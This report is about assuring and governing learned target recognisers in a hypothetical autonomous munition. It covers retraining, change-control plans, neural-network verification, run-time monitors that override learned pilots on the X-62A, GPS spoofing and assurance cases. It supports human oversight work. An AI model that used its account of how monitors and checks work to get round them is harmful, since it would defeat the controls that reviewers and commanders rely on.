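An experiment with medical images is closer to what happens when a programme office buys a new camera. The researchers made ten versions of a model that detects eye disease, again changing only the random starting values in the last stage of training. The versions differed more on images from a type of camera not used in training. Two of them had nearly the same relation between score and actual disease on the four camera types used in training, but clearly different relations on the fifth. If the munition's recogniser behaved like this, a threshold of 0.8 could be strict in one version and lax in the next,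 although both had passed the same test.

Approving a process is therefore reasonable only if every version it produces goes through the stress tests as well as the standard one. Reviewers can also ask the makers to train, say, ten copies of the recogniser with different seeds and test them all on snow, dust and low sun. If the copies perform similarly, the design and data probably determine the behaviour in those conditions. If some detect 80% of tanks in snow and others 60%, detection in snow depends partly on chance, and good results from one version are weak evidence of how the next will perform.

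### The demand for speed

The directive also requires the programme to demonstrate, before fielding, that engineers can reprogramme the weapon fast enough for "timely correction of any unintended system behaviors" that appear in service. This is a safety requirement, because a munition that starts to attack tractors, for example, needs to be corrected quickly.

But each repair also makes part of the evidence out of date. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 flights without a failure, or 30 days at ten flights a day. If the makers release a new version every month, testers will finish with one version about when the next one arrives.

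Advocates of fast updates usually cite the war in Ukraine, where drone makers on both sides have reportedly changed radios and software within weeks of encountering new jamming. However, changing a radio frequency does not change the image recogniser, and public accounts often do not distinguish new code from a retrained model. These accounts are good evidence that an enemy's methods change quickly, but weaker evidence of how often anyone retrains a recogniser or what tests follow.

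If testers kept the camera footage from the 299 flights, they can recover some of the lost time, because a computer could run the new version through it in hours. If the new version makes the same decisions throughout, it has passed the same trial, provided that its makers did not train it on that footage. Once it decides differently, the rest of the recording is no longer a reliable guide, because the aircraft would have turned towards something else. The old footage also doesn't show the net that led to the update. *RADE* therefore recommends testing each update on a permanent set of old cases and a fresh set from changed conditions. For the munition, that could mean replaying the old footage, then flying a short series of tests over vehicles under the new net.

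The permanent test set also becomes less useful if the makers learn which old cases the new version failed and retrain it until it passes them, because those cases have then become training data. The testers should therefore withhold some of the footage from the makers.

#### "Material change" in the counter-drone memorandum

The September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone weapons favours speed more directly. A service that has reviewed the safety of a counter-drone weapon may not repeat the review for the same "system, configuration and use case" unless a material change introduces a new risk, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a reprint of the department's press release. ExecutiveGov reports that if another service or federal agency has already cleared a component, a configuration or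 a test result, approvers must also use the existing documents to speed up their decision.

Most of this is sensible. The navy can learn a good deal about a jammer from the army's review of it, and repeating the review could leave a base undefended for months. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that the Pentagon's counter-drone task force is to keep a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures.

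The rule is harder to apply to a counter-drone gun with a learned component. A retrained recogniser is arguably a new configuration, in which case the ban on repeat reviews would not apply. ExecutiveGov's summary of the rule omits the important word "configuration". If officials decide that the configuration is unchanged because the hardware and code are the same, somebody has to show that retraining was a material change that creates a new risk to justify another review. But new errors are usually visible only after tests, so an official who needs proof of a new risk before ordering a review may never get it.

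The services could avoid this by treating every retrained model as a new configuration and giving it a short, automated check. Only versions that fail the check or change too many decisions would need a full safety review. The check could take an afternoon, so it would be consistent with the memorandum's purpose. A mistake by a counter-drone gun usually means losing a drone, but it could also bring down a crewed aircraft, as a Patriot battery did in 2003 when it mistook a British Tornado for a missile.

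Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memorandum dated 5 November. The edits Vincent (2026) describes in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* concern which lawyers coordinate the reviews. They do not define "material change".

### Ways to govern change

The simplest policy is to freeze the recogniser for as long as the weapon is in service. The recogniser then stays as it was when tested, but battlefield conditions may no longer match the test conditions. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 vehicles in an area are tanks, and a new camouflage net cuts the munition's detection rate from 95% to 60%. It now nominates 12 tanks as targets instead of 19, while still wrongly nominating about 10 other vehicles. The share of wrong nominations rises from 34% to 45%, although the recogniser is no worse at rejecting other vehicles. A freeze is safe only if someone will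 withdraw the weapon when conditions change.

A second policy is to agree on the permitted changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, does this for software that learns from data. Under a law passed in December 2022, a maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for a device. In its guidance, the FDA asks the maker to describe the planned changes, set out how it will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without a new application for each one. Changes outside the plan go through the ordinary rules.

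A plan for the munition might contain these terms:

- the makers may add images of armoured vehicles under new nets or paint, but may not add a class of target or change the camera;
- on an independent test set, the false alarm rate must stay at or below 1% and detection at or above 90%, with separate results for each listed condition;
- the new version must not accept any image of a bus or an ambulance that the old version rejected, in a set of at least 3,000;
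- if an update misses any of these limits, the old version stays in service until reviewers have examined the new one.

If a test on 3,000 independent images finds no new errors, the true rate of such errors is below about 0.1% by the 3/n rule, a limit that a reviewer can state and defend. The directive does not explicitly provide for such a plan, but it requires a new senior review only when a weapon falls outside the scope of the earlier one. Officials could therefore define that scope to include future versions that stay within the limits.

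Makers can also aim for such limits during training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that capped newly wrong answers at zero or a fixed share. In practice, that work turned the cap into a penalty, which makes violations less likely but doesn't rule them out, so testers still have to measure the result. The paper's own method allows an update to replace an answer only by declining to answer. A munition could do something similar by carrying both versions and attacking only what both accept. It would then never attack an object that the old version would have rejected on the same image. However, it would also keep missing the tanks that the old version missed, so this method can reduce false alarms but can't help the munition recognize tanks under new camouflage nets.

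The comparison with medicine is imperfect because diseases do not adapt to diagnostic software, and a hospital can usually find out later whether a diagnosis was right. A weapon's makers cannot list the enemy's next countermeasures when they write the plan, but they can set limits on how the weapon behaves after any update. A plan for a weapon should therefore rely more on these limits than on a list of expected changes.

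Staged release means giving the new version to a few units first. The safest first stage uses no warhead. A reconnaissance drone could carry the new recogniser over the same ground while people compare its choices with what is there. A unit could then launch a small number of armed munitions and keep the old version ready as a fallback. This can catch gross faults, but 50 flights without a wrong strike are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%. In the armed stage, the first sign of a fault may be a wrong strike, so the commander should choose places where few civilians could be hurt.

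The remaining approach is to decide in advance which observations will stop launches or reopen the review. One trigger could be any confirmed strike on a vehicle that the commander did not intend to hit. This depends on somebody finding out what the munition hit, so a unit that cannot do so should not treat the absence of reports as a good safety record. Another trigger could be a marked rise in the share of objects that score just below the threshold. Engineers can calculate this share from recorded scores without knowing what the objects were, but it would miss errors that the recogniser makes with high confidence, as happened in the Air Force's experimental program.

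## Which limits on behaviour can be proved

Trials and replayed footage can show that a recogniser seldom makes a mistake, but they cannot rule one out. For some limits, a reviewer can ask for a proof instead. Engineers call a system's behaviour bounded if they can show that, under stated assumptions, it will never do X, or will do X with probability at most p. The assumptions matter as much as the limit, because nobody can prove without them that the hypothetical munition will never leave its 10 by 10 km area. Engineers might prove that it will stay inside if its position is accurate to 20 m, the wind stays below 15 m/s and its control surfaces work.

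Some of the munition's limits apply to things that can be measured, namely its operating area, flight time, speed and the number of things it can strike. A simple program can check these limits against a clock, a position and a speed reading. Other limits, such as "attack only armoured vehicles" or "never attack an ambulance", depend on what the target is. No instrument on board can measure that, so the munition has to rely on the recogniser's score, which is what the reviewer doubts.

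Measurable limits are useful even to a reviewer who does not trust the recogniser at all. If the recogniser treated every object as a target, the munition would still strike only once, somewhere in 100 square kilometres, within the permitted flight time. A commander might accept that worst case over empty desert, but not over a farming district with 600 tractors and lorries.

### Proofs about a neural network

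Modern image recognisers are usually neural networks, formulas made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers and adds the results. In a common design, it then replaces a negative total with zero and passes the result to the next layer. Formally verifying a network means proving that its output has some property for every input in a defined set, including inputs nobody has tried.

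The property that researchers most often try to prove for image networks is local robustness. A recogniser is locally robust around an image if every other image within a distance e of it receives the same label. Distance here usually means the largest change in any one pixel value. If x₀ is an image of a tank that scores 0.93 and the munition's threshold is 0.8, engineers have to prove that

f(x; w) ≥ 0.8 for every x in which each pixel value is within e of its value in x₀.

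Testers could not check this by trying every variant of an image. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value can stay the same or move up or down by one or two steps, there are about 10^2,147 variants.

Interval bounds cover all the variants in one calculation. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, where a lies in [0.4, 0.6] and b in [0.1, 0.3]. Its smallest possible output is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and its largest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1, so the output always lies in [0.5, 1.1].

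These bounds are exact for one unit but become loose in later layers. Suppose a second unit computes a + b, which lies in [0.5, 0.9], and a unit in the next layer subtracts the second output from the first. Subtracting the intervals gives a range from 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 to 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6. But the result is (2a − b) − (a + b) = a − 2b, which ranges only from −0.2 to 0.4. The bound of −0.4 is impossible to reach because a would have to be 0.4 to give the first unit its lowest value and 0.6 to give the second its highest.

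The intervals alone could not prove that this result stays above −0.35, even though it does. Engineers could complete the proof by splitting the range of a in half and calculating each half separately, which raises the lower bound to −0.3. The best tools combine such splitting with bounds that account for how units depend on one another. In a large network, there can be too many pieces for the computer to finish in the time available.

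### What verification tools can handle

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, reported 24 sets containing 3,373 problems in the main track. The winning tool solved 3,164 of these problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182.

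The size of a network in the competition is by itself a poor guide to what the tools can do, because the problems are often narrow. The largest network had 138 million internal values, enough for serious image recognition, but some of its 18 problems concern changes to a single pixel. Other networks are simplified versions of the ones engineers would use. The two vision transformers, a common modern design, had at most 76,000 internal values each, and an object detector was tested on images of only 52 by 52 pixels.

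A better guide is how many images a classifier labels correctly under every permitted change. One set of problems came from classifiers trained to make proofs easier, and the table gives results for their standard-width versions. A step is 1/255 of the full brightness range.

| Images | Permitted change to each pixel value | Correct on the original image | Proved correct under every permitted change |
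|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 2 steps | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1 step | 41.2% | 27.8% |

The classifier trained to withstand eight steps made far more errors on ordinary photographs than the one trained to withstand two. The munition's recogniser only has to accept or reject, so it would probably lose less accuracy. But a ministry might still have to choose between a recogniser that is right more often and one for which engineers can prove more of the answers.

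The tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues list 94 results from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, one from the winner, and none from the runner-up, which its makers built in two months with an AI coding assistant. A reviewer should therefore ask for confirmation from a second tool. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that another program can check.

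### Why the proofs stop at sampled images

A robustness proof covers one image and images that differ from it only slightly. One set of competition problems concerns a camera movement of about 0.00001 m, which the munition, flying at 40 m a second, covers in a quarter of a microsecond. A photograph taken a second later would differ from the first by more than two steps at many pixels, so the proof would not cover it. Even if engineers proved robustness around 10,000 summer images of tanks and tractors, those proofs would not cover a tractor in snow.

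Local robustness does not make the label correct. A recogniser that learned from bad labels to accept excavators could still be locally robust, and the proof would show only that small changes to the image do not correct the error.

Reviewers care about whether the recogniser accepts every image that shows an armoured vehicle and rejects the rest. To try to prove that it does, engineers would need a formula that defines the set of those images in terms of pixel values. The munition could use such a formula in place of the recogniser, but nobody can write one, which is why the makers used training.

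The missing formula is a bigger obstacle than the neural network. In another set of competition problems, small networks advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Their five inputs are physical quantities that describe the aircraft's situation, so researchers can state a property over whole ranges of them. A further set requires proofs that cover every state of a simple controlled machine within fixed bounds, where two to six numbers are enough to describe the machine. If the munition had a learned autopilot, engineers might prove some limits on its steering in the same way.

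Researchers have tried to work around the missing formula by using a second network that generates images. In one competition problem, a generator produces an image of a vehicle at a stated distance, and the verification tool has to prove that another network estimates that distance correctly. Engineers can write this property down because the stated distance is a number. However, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator can't produce an image of a tractor half buried in snow, the proof doesn't cover that case. Somebody also has to show that the generated images resemble real ones.

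A measurable quantity can sometimes stand in for part of what a category means. For example, a munition could be programmed not to attack anything less than 5 m long, with length calculated from a rangefinder reading and the object's size in the image. This rule would protect people on foot and most cars if the measurement were accurate, but it would not protect buses or many ambulances.

### Monitors that take over

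A run-time monitor is a simpler, separately checked program that overrides a learned component when the machine approaches a set limit. To prove that the machine stays within that limit, engineers then need to analyse only the monitor and the machine's movement, and can assume the learned component might do anything. Monitors also fit the Department of Defense's principle that AI should be "governable", which includes being able to disengage a system that shows unintended behaviour.

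Monitors differ in how they intervene. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022), a filtering monitor adjusts commands slightly, while a switching monitor substitutes a planned manoeuvre and then returns control. A latched monitor keeps control until specified conditions hold. A latched monitor would be the obvious choice when the munition's time runs out, because nobody would want the recogniser to regain control.

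Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a monitor that blends commands. They tested it on the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. The monitor needs a model of how the aircraft moves, a function that is positive while the aircraft is within its limits, and a backup manoeuvre, in this case a level turn through 180 degrees. It repeatedly predicts what would happen if the backup manoeuvre began at once, and takes the smallest margin along that path as h. Then

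command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh) and β is a positive constant.

Far from any limit, h is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. At the limit, h is 0, λ is 1 and the backup manoeuvre has full control. The researchers prove that an aircraft that starts in the safe region will always stay there if it moves as the model predicts.

In September 2024 a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on acceleration, altitude and position in 14 tests over five flights. The researchers count all 14 as successes. In the altitude test, the aircraft stayed between its floor of 18,700 feet and its ceiling of 22,700 feet. But in the acceleration test it went past the limits by a fraction of a g, because the controls took time to respond. The model had predicted no overshoot. It also treated the aircraft as a single point and ignored the wind.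 The overshoot is a good reason to set a monitor's limits inside the real ones.

A person was flying in these tests, so they provide evidence about the monitor but not about its use with a machine-learning pilot. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) paired a related monitor with a neural-network controller, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

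A monitor gives a real guarantee only if its sensors are trustworthy, its fallback is safe wherever it takes over, and it has enough time to act. The time it needs depends on how tightly the aircraft can turn. In a level turn at speed V and bank angle φ, the radius is

R = V² / (g tan φ),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 40 m/s and 45 degrees, the munition needs about 163 m. If its position could be wrong by 20 m and its controls take half a second to respond, it must start turning about 200 m before the boundary. A 10 m/s tailwind would add roughly another 70 m.

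A safe fallback may be harder to find for a munition than for an aircraft. An F-16 can fly level and return to base, but a munition that is low on fuel has to come down somewhere. Its makers could program it to disarm its warhead and dive, but that is safe only if nobody is underneath. The munition also cannot turn away after a certain point in its final dive onto a target. To rule out a strike outside the permitted area, the monitor must check the target's location before that dive begins.

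#### Jamming and false positions

A program that keeps the munition within a boundary on a map, known as a geofence, needs to know where the munition is. An enemy who jams satellite navigation drowns out the signals, so the receiver can no longer calculate a position. The munition can estimate its movement from its own accelerometers, but small errors build up. If the measured acceleration is wrong by a constant amount b, the position is wrong after t seconds by about

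½bt².

With b at 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, the error is 18 m after one minute and 1.8 km after ten. The monitor can keep its guarantee by moving the boundary inwards as the possible error grows. After ten minutes, only the central 6.4 km by 6.4 km would remain, about 41% of the original area. The munition would have to end its flight before it ran out of permitted space.

Spoofing, in which an enemy transmits false navigation signals, is worse because the receiver still reports a position. If that position is 3 km west of the true one, the munition can fly 3 km beyond the eastern boundary before the monitor reacts. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) reports that spoofing has interfered with US border-agency drones near Mexico. Engineers can check satellite positions against data from inertial sensors or cameras, but the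 survey notes that stealthy attacks are hard to detect.

*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor that uses past measurements to work out every plausible state of a drone, then allows only commands that are safe in all of them. It kept a real drone safe during a simulated attack on its sensors. The drone has less freedom to move when more states are plausible, so jamming and spoofing could still make a munition with this monitor useless, even when they cannot make it leave its area.

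### The X-62A and its learned pilots

The X-62A shows how freely a learned component can be flown under a monitor when nobody can prove that the component is safe. In December 2022 AI agents flew the aircraft in 12 tests, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Breaking Defense reported that on one of those days a completely different AI flew it less than two hours after the first had landed, and that engineers could alter an algorithm and fly again within hours. In September 2023 the programme staged dogfights between the X-62A and crewed F-16s, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. The team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 flights, according to the laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.

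The school could allow such rapid changes because it did not change an older safety system. That system, which dates from the late 1990s, monitors more than 200 limits, The Air Current reported. When the aircraft nears one of them, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said every test had counted as "low risk", meaning no more dangerous than ordinary F-16 flying.

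The same arrangement would help with retraining. If the makers replace the munition's recogniser every month, the proof that the munition stays in its area remains valid as long as the monitor, the sensors and the aircraft stay the same. The makers would still have to repeat the tests of what the munition attacks.

The X-62A's safety record is much weaker evidence about target selection. Its safety system protects the aircraft from dangerous flying, and no limit on speed or acceleration would stop an agent from choosing the wrong aircraft to attack. The last safeguard was a pilot in the cockpit, and the munition has no pilot. Conditions in such tests can also be mild. Hobbs and colleagues planned a hypothetical flight test of a neural-network controller on the X-62A or a Learjet, and assumed daylight, clear weather and no nearby traffic except a plane taking photographs.

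*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) pointed out that the X-62A lacked real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative adversaries. Its point about sensors is now partly out of date. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes how an AI agent used live infrared data in April 2026 to steer the aircraft towards an airborne target. Lockheed Martin counted 27 intercepts of a crewed T-38 jet in eight flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*.

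A parallel programme that month put another company's agent on the aircraft and tested stronger rules to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users. The next upgrade will add a radar, more computing power and modern communications, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*. Kohler mentions neither decoys nor jamming, and does not say how often the agent pursued the wrong object. The intercepts are therefore evidence that an agent can fly using live sensor data, but they provide very little evidence that it can tell a target from something else.

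### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A munition could also be programmed not to attack when its camera shows something unlike its training images. An unfamiliar-input detector usually converts each image into a list of features, measures how far that list is from those of the training images, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a cutoff. The recogniser's own confidence score is a poor substitute, since the Air Force's experimental target recogniser gave high confidence scores even when it was mostly wrong.

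Such a detector works best when the whole scene has changed. Suppose it flags 5% of images from familiar places and 60% of images of snow. Over 20 separate scenes, it would flag about one if the place were familiar and about 12 if it were snowy, a difference large enough for the munition to use safely as a signal to abort. A single ambulance in an otherwise familiar desert is harder to catch because the detector would have to flag that one image, and a plywood tank might look entirely familiar.

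Lowering the cutoff catches more unfamiliar objects but also makes the munition reject more real tanks. Testers can measure both rates for the kinds of unfamiliar object they think to test, but they cannot prove that the detector will flag every kind, because no formula completely defines "unfamiliar" either. The detector's features often come from a trained network, which may fail to capture the detail that matters.

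### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to attach a guaranteed error rate to a model's answers without knowing how the model works. The method produces a set of possible labels for each image in place of a single one. For the munition, the set might contain "armoured vehicle", "other" or both, and the munition would attack only if "armoured vehicle" were the sole label. Engineers choose an error rate α and use labelled images kept out of training, called the calibration set, to decide when to drop a label. The guarantee is

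P(the set contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means the calibration images and the new image are equally likely to have arrived in any order. This holds, for example, if someone draws them all at random from the same collection.

In a simple case of the method, engineers run the recogniser on 999 non-targets and let the munition rule out the label "other" only if a new object scores higher than all 999. If the new object is also a non-target and all 1,000 are exchangeable, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that the munition wrongly rules out "other" is at most 1 in 1,000. This limit holds even for a bad recogniser, although a munition using one would hardly ever attack anything.

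Calibrating on non-targets alone is important because a guarantee that averages over all objects could hold at 99% even if the method were wrong about every armoured vehicle, as long as only 2 vehicles in 1,000 were armoured. The guarantee for non-targets applies to each object rather than to a whole flight, so the chance of a wrong acceptance could be about 3% in a flight that passes 30 non-targets. It also averages over possible calibration sets, and about one set in 20 would leave the munition with an actual false alarm rate above 0.3%. The 3/n rule gives the same limit for about 1,000 trials without a failure.

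Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. If the 999 non-targets come from summer desert and the munition flies over farmland at harvest time, one in ten of the slurry tankers there might score higher than anything in the calibration set, and the formula would still give 1 in 1,000. An enemy who chooses what appears in front of the camera breaks the assumption on purpose. Engineers who know how common each kind of image is in the new place can correct for the shift by weighting the calibration images, as in importance sampling, but weighting can't correct for objects that the calibration set lacks altogether.

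Some verification tools now use the same method on networks too large for exact proofs. Engineers can generate the altered images themselves, so exchangeability is much easier to ensure than on a battlefield. The method gives a bound on the probability that the label changes, which is weaker than a proof that it cannot change.

### Matching methods to limits

The table matches each method to the munition's limits.

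| Method | What it can support | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Run-time monitor | Limits on area, time and speed, while sensor errors stay within a known range and the fallback works | "Only armoured vehicles" |
| Proof over physical inputs | Limits on a small learned controller's commands, over a stated range of conditions | Limits that depend on what an image shows |
| Local robustness proof | The same label for tiny changes to a sampled image | Correct labels in scenes that nobody sampled |
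| Unfamiliar-input detector | A measured chance of aborting in tested kinds of new scene | A promise to notice every unfamiliar object |
| Conformal prediction | A maximum false alarm rate for objects exchangeable with the calibration set | "Never", or any rate after an unknown shift |

No software proof is needed to show that each munition can strike only once, because the strike destroys it. No method in the table can directly prove that a munition will never attack an ambulance. A commander can come closest by choosing an area that ambulances cannot enter and relying on a monitor to keep the munition inside it. The guarantee then depends on the area staying free of ambulances for the whole flight, which people can check by watching the roads.

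## The evidence a reviewer can ask for, and decisions when it falls short

A review file for the hypothetical munition might hold a proof about its boundary monitor, results from a few hundred flights, records about the training images and a list of known faults. Somebody has to explain why this material makes the weapon good enough to approve, and an assurance case is that explanation in writing. It states a claim, presents the evidence, argues from the evidence to the claim, and lists the argument's assumptions.

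*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), provides reusable patterns for such arguments and a process for gathering the evidence. The process has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. It produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked example for a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians.

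*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out that AMLAS covers models that learn from labelled examples before use. AMLAS therefore suits a frozen recogniser but not one that learns in flight. The safety requirements it sets for a model always concern performance and robustness. They would cover how often the recogniser accepts a tractor as a target, but not whether the commander wanted a particular tank destroyed, so the case for the whole weapon has to address that. Hawkins and colleagues also had in mind fields such as health care, cars and factories, where deliberate deception is much less of a problem than in war.

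### A short case for the munition

Suppose the makers claim, with 95% confidence, that at most 1 in 100 flights over open desert in summer daylight will end in a wrong strike. The munition could make a wrong strike by leaving its permitted area or by choosing the wrong target inside it, so the makers split the 1% into 0.1% for the first and 0.9% for the second.

| Part of the case | Evidence | Assumption |
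|---|---|---|
| At most 0.1% of flights leave the permitted area | Proof about the run-time monitor; bench tests of sensors and controls | Position errors stay within the range in the proof |
| At most 0.9% of flights end in a wrong strike inside the area | Captive flights over 332 different places without a wrong choice, judged against the commander's written intent | The places are a fair sample of those where troops will use the munition |
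| Munitions in service behave like the one in the trial | Matching software, camera and computer | Nobody changes the threshold or the camera settings |
| Crews launch only in approved conditions | Exercises with ordinary crews | Crews under fire behave as they did in the exercises |

The zero-failure rule requires 332 places here, rather than the 299 it would require for the full 1%, because the boundary takes up part of that allowance. Without the table, a programme office could easily fly 299 times and forget that the munition can fail in other ways.

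The case is weakest where it applies results from the trial locations to the locations of use. Suppose 1 flight in 10 will pass over building sites, which the trial left out, and the chance of a wrong strike on those flights is 20%. Even if the rate on other flights is 0.9%, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.9% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.8%, nearly three times the claimed rate.

Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that the places flown over in the trial are a fair sample, and treats the trial's 95% as a degree of belief. The argument then supports only 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%, confidence in the second row. Flying over another 3,000 places chosen in the same way could raise this to 80% at most. Having an independent office draw the places at random from the approved region would help more, because it would strengthen the assumption that the sample is fair.

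The people who write an assurance case usually want the weapon approved, and they can leave out an awkward assumption without noticing. Reviewers should ask someone outside the programme to write the opposing case, giving the best reason to doubt each row.

### What to ask for

The table lists seven items that would let a reviewer check such a case.

| Item | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
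| Approved conditions | Where the test results should apply | The list may omit something that affects the recogniser, such as the length of shadows |
| Origin and coverage of training data | Which scenes the recogniser has had a chance to learn | A million images may come from three places, and good coverage does not show what the recogniser learned |
| Results for each condition, with intervals | Where performance falls, and how sure the testers are | An average can hide a bad condition, and a small sample can hide a bad rate |
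| Every failure that anyone found | Known weaknesses, including those the makers have repaired | A short list may mean a good weapon or a brief search |
| Independent adversarial testing | What a determined opponent could achieve | The testers may have had less time or access than an enemy will |
| Identity of the tested version | Whether the results belong to the weapon in service | The software may match while the camera or threshold differs |
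| Monitoring plan and withdrawal triggers | Whether anyone would notice a decline and act on it | A munition that destroys itself may leave no record of what it hit |

A 95% interval gives the range of true rates that fit a test result reasonably well. If the recogniser detects 950 of 1,000 armoured vehicles, the interval runs from about 93.5% to 96.3%. If only 20 of those vehicles were in dust and it detected 18, the detection rate in dust is 90%, but the interval runs from about 68% to 99%. A commander who expects dust should plan for the lower end of that interval. If the report covers 20 conditions, about one of the 95% intervals will miss the true rate by chance, so a single odd result should lead to a repeat test before anyone draws conclusions from it.

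Reviewers can estimate the number of undiscovered kinds of failure with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 20 kinds, a second team working separately finds 15, and 5 appear on both lists. The first team found 5 of the second team's 15, or a third, so it may have found about a third of all kinds, which would put the total at about 60. The two lists contain 30 different kinds, which leaves about 30 undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

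Engineers can identify a version by its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a file. Changing even one of the recogniser's internal values changes the code. The fingerprint should cover everything that affects a decision to attack, including the threshold and the program that prepares each image. If it covered only the internal values, it would stay the same when someone lowered the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6.

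### What existing rules compel

Britain has the fullest public set of requirements, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually cited as JSP 936. It applies to all the ministry's AI projects, from personnel software to weapons. In JSP 936, "must" marks a duty and "should" marks recommended practice.

The ministry's Defence AI Centre supplemented it in 2026 with the AI Practitioner's Handbook, which the law firm Burges Salmon describes as an indication of how the ministry expects suppliers to provide evidence in practice. According to a 2025 copy of *Supporting Resources*, a guide for project teams, the second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, was not open to the public. Outsiders could therefore read the duties but not the full method for rating a weapon's risk.

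The American requirements are spread over several documents, including the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, its manual on operational testing of AI, and a September 2026 instruction on software.

| Item | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Approved conditions | Teams must define them and tell operators | Tests must be realistic, and commanders must use the weapon consistently with its approval |
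| Training data | Teams must document its origin, and should show that it is relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Personnel must be able to audit data sources, and testers must get access to training data |
| Results by condition | Teams must test across the approved conditions and at their edges | Testers must use an independent test set |
| Failures | Teams must tell the risk owner about remaining vulnerabilities, and should list known errors | Testers must analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour |
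| Adversarial testing | Teams must analyse how an enemy could interfere | Tests must include attempts to deceive the model |
| Version | Teams must control changes to all data that influence the AI's output | Software projects must record models and versions, though perhaps not for weapons |
| Monitoring | Teams must monitor performance and surroundings, and withdraw a system that behaves unacceptably | A monitoring regime must be in place before fielding |

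Neither column explicitly requires intervals or a complete list of failures. The Ministry of Defence comes close to requiring intervals, since teams must demonstrate performance targets to a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. However, a cover note describes much of the ministry's document as an ideal end state, and teams that can't comply with a "must" requirement may depart from it if they assess and manage the added risk.

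#### Does the American software instruction cover weapons?

The newest American rules are in the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September. Software projects must keep "a record of models, versions, and significant datasets used to generate or test software" and include it in an evidence package, so that officials can assess risks and trace "AI-driven components" to their origins.

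The instruction almost certainly covers the munition's software in general. It applies to programmes that contain software, whatever their cost, and its scope clause has no exemption for weapons. It is less clear whether the record-keeping clause covers the recogniser, because that clause is in a part on AI in software development, which mostly concerns tools that write code. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, also presents the instruction mainly as rules for using AI to develop software.

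On a narrow reading, the department wants a record of any coding assistant that helped write the munition's fuel rule, but not of the recogniser, because nobody used it to generate or test software. On a broader reading, the recogniser counts too, because it is software that the training images "generated". The broader reading fits the stated purpose better, but the instruction cites neither Directive 3000.09 nor the manual on testing AI in weapons, so its drafters may not have been thinking of munitions.

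A neighbouring clause, which is easier to apply, requires the military to set measurable benchmarks for each "AI-enabled capability", verify satisfactory performance before deployment, and monitor the benchmarks continuously during operation. The invented munition is clearly such a capability. The clause lets each part of the department choose the benchmarks.

The instruction also leaves a gap at the start of a programme, because it excludes software paid for from research and prototype budgets until the software enters acquisition or operational use. The makers could train the first recogniser as a prototype, keep poor records, and find years later that nobody can reconstruct which images they used. Parts of the department can also request exceptions. A programme office that expects to need the record should therefore require it in the first contract, whichever reading is correct.

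### Obstacles to getting the evidence

Suppliers often regard training data and a model's internal values as trade secrets. A ministry has the most leverage before it signs a contract, and much less once its troops depend on the weapon. The Ministry of Defence recommends that contracts address access to data, algorithms and models, and settle who owns them. The Department of War requires enough rights to operate, maintain and modify software over the long term. A supplier might argue that these rights do not cover the original training images.

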